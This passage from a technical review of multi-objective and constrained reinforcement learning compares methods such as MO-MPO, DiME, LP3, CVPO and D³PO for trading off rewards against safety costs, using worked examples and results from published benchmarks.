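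Changing the radii or mixture weights would not stop C from losing probability. Each improved policy multiplies an action's probability by a factor proportional to exp(Q_k/η_k). Because the exponential function curves upwards, if a mixture of A and B beats C on every objective, the mixture's average factor is also higher than C's factor in every improved policy. C's share of the probability therefore falls under any average of these policies. DiME's success on the concave front thus depends on its Gaussian policy as well as on the averaging. A Gaussian has only one peak, so the policy can settle between −1 and 1, where a more flexible policy would not stay.

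With unrestricted policies, the advantage of averaging is that the designer can control the mixture. In an example by Qiu and colleagues, one action earns 0.2 on the first reward and 0.8 on the second, and another earns 0.8 and 0.2. Every mixture of the two has the same weighted sum under equal weights, and one action is strictly better under any other weights, so no choice of weights can single out a 70/30 mixture. Radii do specify a mixture, such as the 88/12 split between fast and slow approaches in the earlier example.

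Averaging isn't the only way to get this control. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max over k of w_k · (best achievable J_k − J_k(π)).

In their example, the weight on the first reward equals the probability of the action that favours it, apart from a negligible correction. The rule can also select C when only A, B and C are available. The best achievable return is 10 and the lowest cost is 2, so the shortfalls in return and cost are 0 and 6 for A, 4 and 0 for B, and 3 and 3 for C. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C, so the rule selects C. It selects C for any weight on the return between about 0.43 and 0.67.

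However, the shortfalls have units, so the problem of reward scales returns. The rule is also hard to combine with ordinary critics, because an episode's score is no longer the sum of its steps' scores. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with a target of 3 on each of two objectives. One step earns 0 and 3, and the next earns 3 and 0. Together they meet both targets, so there is no shortfall, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives a shortfall of about 3.

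### When a mixture is not acceptable

Whether the concave part of a front matters depends on whether the designer will accept policies that choose at random. Roijers and colleagues consider it inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. They also describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, although no set of prices makes it the most valuable. Choosing randomly between the two richer sites would yield more on average, but one client would get nothing each time.

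The same concern applies to safety costs, since half the episodes under the coin flip between A and B cost 8. If each episode of C costs close to 5, a designer who cares about single episodes may give up one point of return to use C. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability, and that the front of such policies can have concave regions.

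Even if randomness is ruled out, alternating between the two extreme options can still beat the middle one. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from earlier work, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount of 0.99, always taking the third action earns 100 on each objective, while alternating between the first two earns about 151 and 149. Alternation beats the third action whenever the discount is above 0.5, but the policy needs to keep track of time. A designer who wants the middle option therefore also needs a reason to reject alternation, such as a client who needs both minerals in every delivery.

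If only the three pure policies are available, C is the best one with a cost of at most 5. Lagrangian training misses it, but a method that solves the constrained problem directly would find it. Röpke and colleagues use this idea in Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, which repeatedly searches for a policy that beats a chosen reference point on every objective. Each search rules out part of the remaining space, whether it succeeds or fails. If every search gives the correct result, the method finds the front to within any chosen tolerance, including the concave parts. However, the maximum number of searches grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and for deterministic policies each search is itself a hard constrained learning problem.

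## How can separately improved policies be made to meet a safety limit?

No formula converts a threshold on the finished policy's cost into a KL radius. Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), a framework that Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead learns the preference, which the radii encode, during training. The designer sets the thresholds, and the algorithm adjusts the radii until the estimated costs meet them.

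### Learning the radii

A round of LP3 with MO-MPO as its policy optimiser goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the policy and record the reward and every cost separately.
2. Update a critic for each of them.
3. Improve the policy with MO-MPO, using the current radii.
4. Compare each estimated cost with its threshold, and change the radii to bring the cost to where it should be.

The framework doesn't specify how step 3 improves the policy or how step 4 learns the preference. If step 3 instead uses a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the reward and λ_k on each cost, and step 4 adds α(Ĵ_k − d_k) to each λ_k, then LP3 with a single learned preference is Lagrangian training. A designer can also enforce a threshold without summing the objectives, because step 4 can adjust radii instead of weights.

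The two-policy illustration from Lagrangian training shows how this works. Treat policy A (return 10, cost 8) and policy B (return 6, cost 2) as two actions in a single decision, and fix the reward's radius at 0.01. The table gives the mixture at which MO-MPO settles for different cost radii, calculated with exact updates:

| Cost radius | Share of A (%) | Return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
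| 0.0090 | 75 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.0100 | 50 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.0112 | 25 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.0254 or more | 2.5 | 6.1 | 2.2 |

With a limit of 5, step 4 has to reach a cost radius of 0.01. The policy then stays at the even mixture, whereas plain multiplier updates kept alternating between A and B. But the cost is very sensitive to this radius, and raising it by a quarter, from 0.0090 to 0.0112, cuts the cost from 6.5 to 3.5. Step 4 must therefore make small changes and give the policy time to settle. With a reward radius of 0.1, the cost is less sensitive, and the same cut requires raising the cost radius from about 0.071 to 0.157.

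As the last row shows, the cost radius no longer binds from 0.0254 upwards. If the limit were 2.1, a rule that adjusted only the cost radius would keep raising it without ever succeeding, even though B meets the limit. The rule would also have to lower the reward's radius.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) argues that LP3 is unstable in the same way as Lagrangian training, because the policy and the preference change at the same time and a bad update to either can make training diverge. LP3 also has less theory behind it than Lagrangian training. A multiplier update is a downhill step on a convex function, but there is no such result for the radii. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) points out that LP3 has no convergence guarantee or bound on violations.

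### Scoring a preference

To learn a preference, the algorithm needs a fitness function, which scores how well the resulting policy meets the designer's requirements. The right function depends on the requirement. If a robot should walk at a set speed, walking too fast is as bad as walking too slowly, so −|J_k − d_k| is a suitable score. For a safety limit, only exceeding the limit matters, which suggests −max(0, J_k − d_k).

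The second function gives the same score to every policy that meets the limit. With a limit of 5, the last three rows of the table all score zero, although their returns range from 6.1 to 8. Return is therefore needed as a second criterion, for example by ranking all policies within the limit by return and placing the rest below them. The even mixture then ranks first. It also ranks first under the equality score, but only because a higher return comes with a higher cost in this example. If a policy with a cost of 3 had a higher return, the equality score would still rank it below one with a cost of exactly 5.

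When there are several rewards, many trade-offs can satisfy the same limit. Huang and colleagues therefore also developed a version of LP3 that learns a distribution over preferences instead of a single one. The policy takes the preference as an input, and training shifts the distribution towards preferences with high fitness. This gives the designer a range of acceptable policies to choose from afterwards, which is useful if nobody knows the exact limit in advance. However, finding out which preferences break a limit generally involves running some policies that break it.

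Other researchers have since tested LP3 on tasks with three or more objectives, with mixed results. Kim and colleagues used simulated robots that must reach goals without hitting obstacles. The single-robot tasks have three objectives: reaching goals, saving energy and limiting collisions. The two-robot tasks have four, because each robot has its own goals and collision limit. LP3 broke a limit in at least one of these tasks. LP3 did about as well as Kim and colleagues' method on a four-legged robot with two rewards and three limits (on balance, body height and the timing of its steps), but worse on a two-legged robot, which falls more easily.

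### One improved policy that respects the limit

Constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO), the method of Liu and colleagues, takes a middle course. Like MPO, it computes only one improved policy and fits a network to it, but the improved policy has to respect the safety limit itself. For a single cost, each update looks for the q that

maximises the average of E_q[Q_r] subject to an average E_q[Q_c] ≤ d and an average KL(q‖π_old) ≤ ε.

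The solution is

q(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp((Q_r(s,a) − λQ_c(s,a))/η),

where λ and η together minimise the convex function

g(η, λ) = λd + ηε + η · average over states of log( average over sampled actions of exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η) ).

This has the same form as an MPO update on a weighted sum, but CVPO solves for λ afresh at every update instead of accumulating past violations of the limit. The slope of g in λ is d minus the predicted cost of q, so the solver raises λ while that cost exceeds d. Like MO-MPO's temperatures, λ can reach the right value before the network has changed.

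Solving for both numbers also makes CVPO as insensitive to reward scales as MO-MPO. It needs only one radius for this, because the threshold determines the trade-off between reward and cost.

A solution exists only if some policy within the radius meets the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that a policy strictly inside the radius meets it, which is a version of Slater's condition. Suppose the current policy in the two-policy illustration runs A 80% of the time, at an expected cost of 6.8, and the limit is 5. The even mixture, which just meets the limit, is at a divergence of 0.22 from the current policy. With ε = 0.1, the lowest-cost policy within the radius still runs A about 60% of the time and costs 5.6, so λ grows without bound and q minimises the cost alone. With ε = 0.25, q can meet the limit in one update.

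The fitted network cannot change that quickly. With an update limit δ of 0.001, it would move from 80% to about 78%, and its cost would fall only to 6.7. Liu and colleagues still recommend making δ much smaller than ε, because this helps the method recover from mistakes. If the old policy met the safety limit and the network has moved away from it by at most δ, the old policy is still within ε of the new one, so the next q can return to it however bad the last fitting step was. Liu and colleagues also prove that λ and η are unique if λ is finite and the action values for reward and cost both vary between actions and are not proportional to each other.

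CVPO was tested on five simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. In one, a car gets more reward for driving fast near the edge of a circle, but leaving a safe zone counts as one violation. In the others, a simple robot or a car has to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, which move in the harder versions. CVPO reached the same reward with 100 to 1,000 times fewer cumulative violations than methods that learn only from fresh experience. Much of that gap probably comes from CVPO's reuse of stored experience.

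CVPO is more fairly compared with SAC, DDPG and TD3, each with a PID-controlled multiplier, because they also reuse experience. They had the same network sizes as CVPO and trained their cost critics in the same way, so they differed mainly in how they updated the policy. CVPO kept to the cost limit better and still earned high rewards. In the last fifth of training, at least three quarters of its measured costs were under the threshold. When Liu and colleagues removed the limit on network updates, CVPO broke the cost limit on the car task with moving obstacles and lost reward on two other tasks. CVPO also takes more computation because it solves an optimisation problem at every update.

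CVPO's optimisation applies the limit to the average predicted cost over a batch of states, with one λ for all of them, so a low predicted cost in one state can offset a high one in another. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the measured costs that CVPO satisfies the limit in each state, not just on average. The multiplier networks of Zhang and colleagues prevent this offsetting by giving each state its own λ.

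### One policy for many limits

The safety limit can change after training. A car, for example, may need a stricter limit in a crowded city than on an empty motorway. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends CVPO to such cases by making the threshold d an input to both the critics and the policy. The method, CCPO, gathers experience with only a few thresholds, computes an improved policy q for many others, and trains one network to imitate them all. CCPO thus distils a separate policy for each threshold, whereas MO-MPO distils one for each objective.

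The hard part is to predict returns and costs for thresholds that the agent has never tried. Yao and colleagues assume that the value of an action is a product of two parts,

Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s,a) · z(d),

where the features ψ describe the state and action and the vector z depends only on the threshold. If z also changes smoothly with d, a few thresholds are enough to estimate it. Their bound on the excess cost shrinks as the number of training thresholds grows, but it relies on both assumptions.

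They collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the finished policy at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. One alternative was SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and the threshold as an extra input. Two others trained a separate policy for each limit with PPO or TRPO and blended the nearest two, so that a limit of 50 uses half of each action from the policies for 40 and 60. The table shows the average amount by which the cost exceeded the limit:

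| Task | CCPO | SAC with threshold input | Blended PPO | Blended TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the smallest average excess on four of the five tasks, though its average was above zero on all five. On Ant-Run, blended TRPO was much safer than CCPO and earned only about 5% less reward. On the other four tasks, giving TRPO six training limits instead of three reduced its average excess from 16.7 to 12.5, still well above CCPO's 0.7.

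An ablation suggests that the factored critics matter more for safety than the separate improved policies do. Removing the critics raised the average excess on Drone-Circle from 0.32 to 8.67, while removing the variational update raised it only to 2.36. The pattern was the same on every task except Ball-Circle.

Later methods learn from a fixed dataset. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains several policies with different trade-offs and, in each state, picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost fits the current limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a single policy that takes the target cost as an input, but still uses a self-adjusting Lagrangian penalty during training.

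### Reducing the cost whenever a limit is broken

Gu and colleagues' algorithm uses constraint rectification, which needs no multipliers or learned radii. In each round, it estimates all rewards and costs. If every cost is within its threshold plus a small tolerance β, it saves the current policy and takes a step to improve the rewards. Otherwise, it picks a cost that is too high and takes a step to reduce only that cost. At the end, it returns one of the saved policies at random.

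CVPO behaves similarly when no policy within its radius meets the limit, since λ then grows until only the cost matters. Constraint rectification makes the switch explicit and has no multiplier that must first grow or later shrink, but its result depends on the step size. If an agent in the two-policy illustration could only jump between A and B, it would save B, switch to A, find the cost too high and switch back. The saved set would contain only B, with a return of 6, although the limit permits a mixture with a return of 8. An agent that changed its mixture gradually would end up close to the limit.

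For problems with finitely many states and actions, Gu and colleagues prove that the expected cost of the returned policy is at most d_k + β, where the tolerance β shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. This expectation averages over the random choice among saved policies, so an individual policy may exceed the bound. In most of their experiments, they corrected violations only after the first 40 epochs, so the agent trained without any limit until then.

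Gu and colleagues compared their method with LP3 on a simulated walker at a cost limit of 1.5. Their method earned a reward of over 800 for moving and over 600 for keeping its height, while LP3 earned a little over 250 and about 800. Each method did better on one objective, so a designer who cared mainly about height would prefer LP3, although Gu and colleagues count the result as a clear win for their method. The result for a humanoid that had to move left and forward is more convincing, because their method earned at least 400 and about 600, compared with about 400 and 300 for LP3.

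Kim and colleagues use a similar recovery step in a method that also distils separate policies. For each preference, they look for the smallest change to the policy that raises every reward by at least a set amount and keeps every predicted cost within its limit. If the policy already breaks a limit, they drop the requirements on the rewards. They repeat this for many preferences and train one network, which takes the preference as an input, to imitate the updated policies. The method met all limits on the legged robots and in the goal-reaching tasks. However, no update may deliberately lower one reward to raise another, so the finished policies may cover only a narrow part of the Pareto front.

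Newer methods mostly try to prevent the policy from going far over a limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) builds on barrier methods, which add a penalty that rises steeply as the policy approaches a limit from the safe side. It changes PPO's loss function so that the policy stays near the path such a method would follow, and reports tighter enforcement of limits and better performance than existing on-policy methods.

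*PACT* (2026) applies the same caution to distillation for robot arms. It increases the multipliers in small steps and keeps each new policy close to the last, because imposing the full constraints at once can push the robot into unfamiliar situations where it can no longer do its task. According to its theorem, the weighted sum of the costs never rises from one step to the next, but one cost can still rise while another falls.

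The same kind of threshold works for language models. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one objective, learned from people's preferences between responses, subject to adjustable minimum levels for the others. As in CVPO, the optimisation works on probability ratios, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a closed-form solution for each step.

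### What a limit on expected cost leaves open

LP3, CVPO and constraint rectification all limit the expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports results for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 20 on six simulated tasks. The average costs ranged from 18.5 to 20.8, and two were slightly over the limit. On two of the tasks, the return fell to nearly zero because a limit that suited the other robots was too strict for the robots in those tasks.

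These methods also depend on their estimates of the cost. If the critic predicts a cost of 4 for a policy whose true cost is 6, LP3 will leave the radii unchanged and CVPO will set λ too low. Gu and colleagues criticise LP3 for this dependence, but their own method also uses estimated costs to decide when to switch. CVPO has another source of error, because its critic predicts the cost of taking a different action once and then following the current policy, whereas the agent will follow the new policy from then on. A larger radius lets the two policies differ more.

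Liu and colleagues give a bound on how far one update can overshoot the limit, but it is slightly looser than the already loose bound for constrained policy optimisation. It also assumes that the previous policy met the limit, which is often untrue early in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter, which checks each action and overrides it if necessary. It notes that physical systems often still need such safeguards during and after training.

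Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, offer a much stronger guarantee. With high probability, their algorithm stays within the expected-cost limits throughout training. They argue that methods which treat safety as another objective can't promise this, because the outcome depends on the chosen preference. LP3 adjusts the preference to the limit, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed in time.

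The stronger guarantee requires a policy that the designer already knows to be safe, such as a cautious rule-based driver, and its expected cost. The algorithm estimates rewards optimistically, to encourage exploration, and costs pessimistically. Before each episode it computes an upper bound C on the cost of its new candidate policy. If C is above the limit d, it runs the safe policy instead with probability

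(C − d) / (C − c_safe),

where c_safe is the safe policy's expected cost. With a limit of 5, a bound of 8 and a safe policy that costs 2, the probability is one half. This is the same coin flip between A and B as before, so "zero violation" still refers to an average.

Learning is slower when the safety margin, d − c_safe, is small. The part of the error bound that depends on the safe policy grows with 1/(d − c_safe)², so halving the margin quadruples that part. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the algorithm can run that policy repeatedly to estimate the cost without breaking the limit. If no safe policy is known, Li and colleagues can only keep the total violation below a constant. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, so they don't cover the continuous robot tasks used to test LP3 and CVPO.

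## Which approach has done better in simulated and real control tasks?

In most published comparisons on control tasks, training with a separate improved policy for each objective does at least as well as training on a weighted sum. The advantage is largest when the weights don't suit the scale of the rewards. It disappeared in one set of experiments where both approaches learned the trade-off during training, as Lagrangian training does.

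Most of this evidence comes from the papers that introduced MO-MPO, DiME and LP3. Abbas Abdolmaleki and Sandy Huang of DeepMind were leading authors on all three, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

### The running humanoid and the robot hand

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared MO-MPO with a version of MPO that also has a separate critic for each objective but takes a weighted sum of their values before computing a single improved policy. The methods differ only in this step, so the comparison isolates its effect. However, the weights stay fixed throughout training, so this baseline is not Lagrangian training.

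In the first task, a simulated humanoid earns up to 1 point per step for running, with the maximum at 10 metres per second, and loses points for using energy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained 100 policies per method, each with a different weight or radius.

The other tasks use a simulated Shadow Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors. In "touch", it has to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force, and in "turn", it has to rotate a dial to a target angle. A penalty for impacts depends on how much the force rises from one step to the next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a rise of 1 newton, 1 for 2 newtons, and almost 5 for 5 newtons, so the hand can avoid most of it by pressing gradually. The experiments tested 10 settings for the weighted sum and 15 for MO-MPO, with three runs per setting.

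In the third hand task, "orient", the objectives are to touch a peg, lift it and turn it upright. These don't conflict, and their rewards have similar scales. Abdolmaleki and colleagues gave all three the same weight or radius and trained ten policies with each method. The hypervolumes were:

| Task | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid run, midway through training | 1.1 million | 3.3 million |
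| Humanoid run, end of training | 6.4 million | 7.1 million |
| Touch, midway through training | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Touch, end of training | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Turn | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Orient | 28,000 | 28,000 |

By the end of training, MO-MPO was ahead of the weighted sum by 11% on running, 1% on touch and 7% on turn. Its lead on running was much larger midway through training, so MO-MPO improved the speed of learning more than the final result. The 1% lead on touch means little, because MO-MPO had 45 policies and the weighted sum had 30, and adding policies can raise a hypervolume but never lower it. The two methods tied on orient, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues expected, because weights are easy to choose when objectives are aligned and on similar scales.

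### What the hypervolumes can show

The ratio of two hypervolumes depends on the reference point, so it doesn't measure how many times more useful one method is than another. For the running task, the reference point is a task reward of 0 and a penalty of 10,000. A policy with a reward of 800 and a penalty of 1,000 therefore has a hypervolume of 800 × 9,000 = 7.2 million. Halving its penalty would raise this to 7.6 million, or by about 6%. If the reference penalty were 2,000, the same improvement would raise the hypervolume from 0.8 million to 1.2 million, or by 50%.

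This matters for the most striking result in the paper, from the experiment in which Abdolmaleki and colleagues multiplied the humanoid's energy penalty by ten. They used three weights or radii with three runs each. The hypervolumes were:

| Penalty | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Ten times larger | 26 million | 69 million |

In the original units, the weighted sum's score fell from 5.0 to 2.6 million, while MO-MPO's rose from 5.9 to 6.9 million. Both methods appear to improve only because the reference point moved to a penalty of 100,000, and identical behaviour would score ten times as much on the new scale.

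In theory, changing the scale should not affect MO-MPO, so its 17% rise roughly indicates how much results vary between batches of runs. The rise is larger than MO-MPO's 11% lead on the original task, but that lead is more reliable than this comparison suggests because it is based on 100 policies per method instead of nine.

The weighted sum did badly because its penalty weights stayed at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when the penalty was made ten times larger. These weights then act like weights of about 0.09, 0.34 and 0.53 on the original scale. The main experiment had tried no weight above 0.15. The experiment shows that MO-MPO needs no correction for the change of scale, but it does not rule out that a weighted sum could solve the rescaled task with corrected weights.

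### How much comes from the critics?

MO-MPO uses both separate critics and separate policies. To find out how much the critics contribute, Abdolmaleki and colleagues also trained the humanoid with plain MPO, which has one critic for the summed reward. The resulting policies earned about as much task reward, up to 800, but incurred twice the energy penalty. The paper sets their hypervolume beside the results for the tenfold penalty:

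| Critics | Improved policies | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| One for the summed reward | One | 2.2 million |
| Separate | One, from a weighted sum | 26 million |
| Separate | One per objective | 69 million |

Separate critics raise the hypervolume by a factor of 12, and separate policies raise it by a further factor of 2.7. In absolute terms, the critics account for 24 million of the total gain of 67 million. By either measure, a large part of MO-MPO's advantage over plain MPO comes from the separate critics, which a weighted-sum method can also use.

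It is unclear from the paper whether the single-critic runs also used the tenfold penalty. If they used the original penalty, the right figures to compare them with are 6.4 million for the weighted sum and 7.1 million for MO-MPO. The critics would then account for 4.2 million of the total gain of 4.9 million, or about 86%.

Besides the number of critics, the ablation also changes how the methods obtain the energy penalty. Plain MPO has to learn it as part of the summed return, whereas the other two methods compute it exactly. Some of the gain may therefore come from computing the penalty instead of learning it, and the gain might be smaller in a task where every cost needs a critic.

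### Motion capture and the real arm

The weighted sum had the larger hypervolume on only one task, imitating human movement, where it scored 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ against 3.41 × 10⁻⁶ for MO-V-MPO, the on-policy version of MO-MPO. The figures are tiny because the hypervolume multiplies five rewards, one of which is only about 0.01. Each run took so much computation that Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried only five weight settings and six radius settings.

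The weighted sum leads because of its extreme policies. MO-V-MPO's policies earned between 0.0103 and 0.0121 for matching joint velocities. The weighted-sum policies that they didn't dominate all earned either at most 0.006 or at least 0.018, and no weighted-sum policy dominated any of MO-V-MPO's. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that a designer wouldn't want policies that neglect or overemphasise one aspect of the movement. They also report that MO-V-MPO's humanoid looked more like the recordings, with less jitter in its feet.

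Their argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to the tasks on which MO-MPO had the larger hypervolume. The settings also made a wider spread likely for the weighted sum. Its weight on joint velocity ranged from 0.1 to 5, a factor of 50. The radii differed by a factor of 10 at most, which changes an objective's influence by a factor of only about 3. Unlike in the other tasks, the weighted-sum method had a single critic, so the difference in results could come from the policies, the critics or both.

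The Sawyer arm is the only real robot in these experiments. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained one policy for it with MO-MPO and two with a weighted sum of the objectives, using weights for insertion and force of 0.95 and 0.05 in one and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other. The arm concentrated on a single objective early in training with the weighted sum, but improved on both throughout training with MO-MPO. The MO-MPO policy matched the better of the two weighted-sum policies on each objective.

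Three training runs are too few to rule out luck. The weights may also have disadvantaged the weighted sum, because the force penalty can outweigh the task reward even at a weight of 0.05, and the experiment included no smaller weight. The experiment shows that MO-MPO can train a real arm with a plausible first choice of radii, which is useful when every run takes time and wears out hardware.

### DiME on the humanoid and on recorded data

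Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested DiME on humanoid walking and running, with the same energy penalty. DiME found better trade-offs than the weighted sum on both tasks. It also had a larger hypervolume than MO-MPO, although the two methods' fronts looked similar.

The version of DiME that takes the mixture weights as an input has a more practical advantage, because its single policy reached a similar front after 500 million steps, as many as each separately trained policy needed. Its five runs varied somewhat, because the humanoid sometimes learned to spin or run sideways.

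The largest set of comparisons concerns offline learning, in which the agent has only a fixed dataset and tries to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Suppose α is the weight on staying close. The weighted-sum method then imitates the recorded actions, but counts each one in proportion to

exp((1 − α)/α · (Q(s,a) − V(s))),

where V(s) is the value of the state. This is the same policy loss as in two established offline algorithms, CRR and AWAC. A single number, α, thus controls both how much closeness matters and how strongly the policy favours highly rated actions. The policy also learns only from actions in the dataset.

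DiME adds its imitation loss to the MPO loss, which scores actions sampled from the current policy, so the agent can learn actions that are absent from the recorded data. This helps if the critic rates those actions correctly, but can do harm if it doesn't, because the agent cannot test them.

The table below gives average returns on nine tasks from the RL Unplugged benchmark. Its last column shows a variant in which a single policy covers all trade-offs and the imitation loss gives more weight to highly rated actions.

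| Task | Weighted sum | DiME | DiME, one policy for all trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 843 | 882 | 881 |
| Cheetah run | 796 | 733 | 806 |
| Finger turn | 515 | 885 | 928 |
| Fish swim | 613 | 652 | 675 |
| Humanoid run | 635 | 638 | 665 |
| Insert ball | 603 | 652 | 693 |
| Insert peg | 410 | 386 | 458 |
| Walker stand | 706 | 955 | 973 |
| Walker walk | 868 | 955 | 970 |

The basic version of DiME beat the weighted sum on seven of the nine tasks, and the variant beat it on all nine, by 18% on average. Finger turn and walker stand account for nearly two thirds of that improvement. These figures use the best result from all the trade-offs tried, so a designer who has to choose a trade-off without testing the policy may do worse.

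DiME had no clear lead over the weighted sum on the D4RL benchmark. In six maze tasks with a four-legged robot, the weighted sum averaged 0.89, the DiME variant in the table 0.88, and DiME with a single policy and ordinary imitation about 0.79. In three kitchen tasks, the order of the two DiME versions reversed, with ordinary imitation scoring 2.55 and the variant 2.13, while the weighted sum scored 2.49. DiME therefore did about as well as the weighted sum on both groups of tasks only if the designer picked the right version for each.

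These results are weaker evidence for separate policies than the MO-MPO comparisons. DiME and the weighted sum differ both in how they combine the objectives and in whether the policy can learn from actions outside the dataset, and the experiments don't show which difference produced the gains.

### When training sets the trade-off itself

An existing policy can be used to speed up the training of a new one. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on three humanoid tasks and two robot arm tasks, with three runs each. For the humanoid, the existing policy was only half-trained and had learned to stand moderately well. The new policy had two objectives, to earn reward and to stay close to the existing policy.

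DiME was easier to use than the weighted sum when the trade-off was fixed. Of the weights tried on the existing policy, DiME did best with 0.25 for the humanoid and 0.5 for the arm. No fixed weight above zero let the weighted sum beat learning from scratch on the humanoid tasks. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute this to the different scales of the two objectives and suggest that a finer search between 0 and 0.25 is necessary.

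They also let training set the weight α on staying close, by gradient descent on

J(α) = α · (average Q − c).

The weight rises while the predicted return is below the threshold c and falls once the return is above it. This is the multiplier update of Lagrangian training, applied to a minimum return instead of a maximum cost. The threshold is set according to the return from fully imitating the existing policy.

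With the learned trade-off, DiME and the weighted sum performed equally well on all five tasks. Both learned much faster than training from scratch and ended up better than pure imitation. This comparison is small, but it is closer to the choice between Lagrangian training and separate policies than the comparisons with fixed weights are. It suggests that separate policies help mainly by making a fixed trade-off easier to choose.

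LP3 also learns the trade-off in order to meet cost thresholds. Huang and colleagues compared it with a Lagrangian baseline on four tasks from the Real World RL suite, on Safety Gym and on a robot pushing task. LP3 did better overall, but the Lagrangian baseline did about as well on one Safety Gym task at some thresholds.

Researchers outside the original group have found less of an advantage for separate policies. Gu and colleagues' method did better than LP3 on a humanoid with two rewards. It combines the rewards in a weighted sum, then corrects the gradients when they conflict or when one dominates. The two methods also enforce the limits differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sum, but it shows that a method based on a weighted sum can beat one with separate policies. In Kim and colleagues' tests, LP3 took about 24 hours to train, while the other methods took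 about 17.

### Combining the objectives later

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) introduced D³PO, a newer method that builds on PPO. D³PO trains a single policy that takes the designer's preference as an input, as DiME's single policy does. The critic predicts each objective's return separately, and the algorithm applies the weights only at the last step, when it adds up the objectives' losses.

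PPO uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. If the action has a positive advantage, PPO gives an incentive to raise this ratio only until it reaches a limit, here 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the incentive is to lower the ratio, and it stops at 0.8. D³PO applies these limits to each objective separately before adding the objectives together.

Suppose two objectives have equal weights, an action has an advantage of +1 for the first and −0.9 for the second, and the action's probability ratio has already passed PPO's clipping limit of 1.2. If the algorithm sums the weighted advantages before clipping, the total is +0.05 and the gradient is zero. If it clips each objective separately, the first contributes no gradient, but the second still pushes the action's probability down with a strength of 0.45.

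Ambadkar and colleagues say this preserves a signal that summing first destroys. They report that summing first cancels 50 to 65% of the total size of the advantages, and that the objectives' gradients oppose each other in 30 to 55% of training steps. But they also prove that both orders give the same gradient while the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. In the example, the advantages still cancel to +0.05 in that range. Applying the limits separately doesn't prevent this cancellation, but it does tend to hold back actions that help one objective and hurt another.

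To measure the effect, they compared three versions over five runs of 1.5 million steps each. The first sums the advantages directly, the second puts them on a common scale before summing, and the third is D³PO. The hypervolumes, in units of 100,000, were:

| Task | Sum first | Rescale, then sum | D³PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 |

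Ambadkar and colleagues conclude that applying the limits separately matters more than rescaling, especially on the humanoid. Their results don't support this for the humanoid, where rescaling added 1.17 and the separate limits 1.09. The separate limits clearly mattered more on the four-legged ant robot. On the one-legged hopper, the differences are too small to interpret given the variation between runs.

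D³PO also uses a diversity term, which penalises the policy if its behaviour doesn't differ enough between similar preferences. The required difference is proportional to the distance between the preferences. Without this term, the hypervolume on the humanoid fell from 3.76 to 2.32 and all preferences led to the same trade-off.

In the main comparison, Ambadkar and colleagues gave every method 5 million steps and five runs on six continuous control tasks. One competitor, C-MORL, is closely related to Lagrangian training. It first trains policies on fixed weights, then extends the front by maximising one objective while multipliers enforce limits on the others. The hypervolumes were:

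| Task | Number of objectives | C-MORL | Best other competitor | D³PO | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 10⁵ |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.62 | 1.70 | 2.20 | 10⁷ |
| Ant | 2 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 2.88 | 10⁵ |
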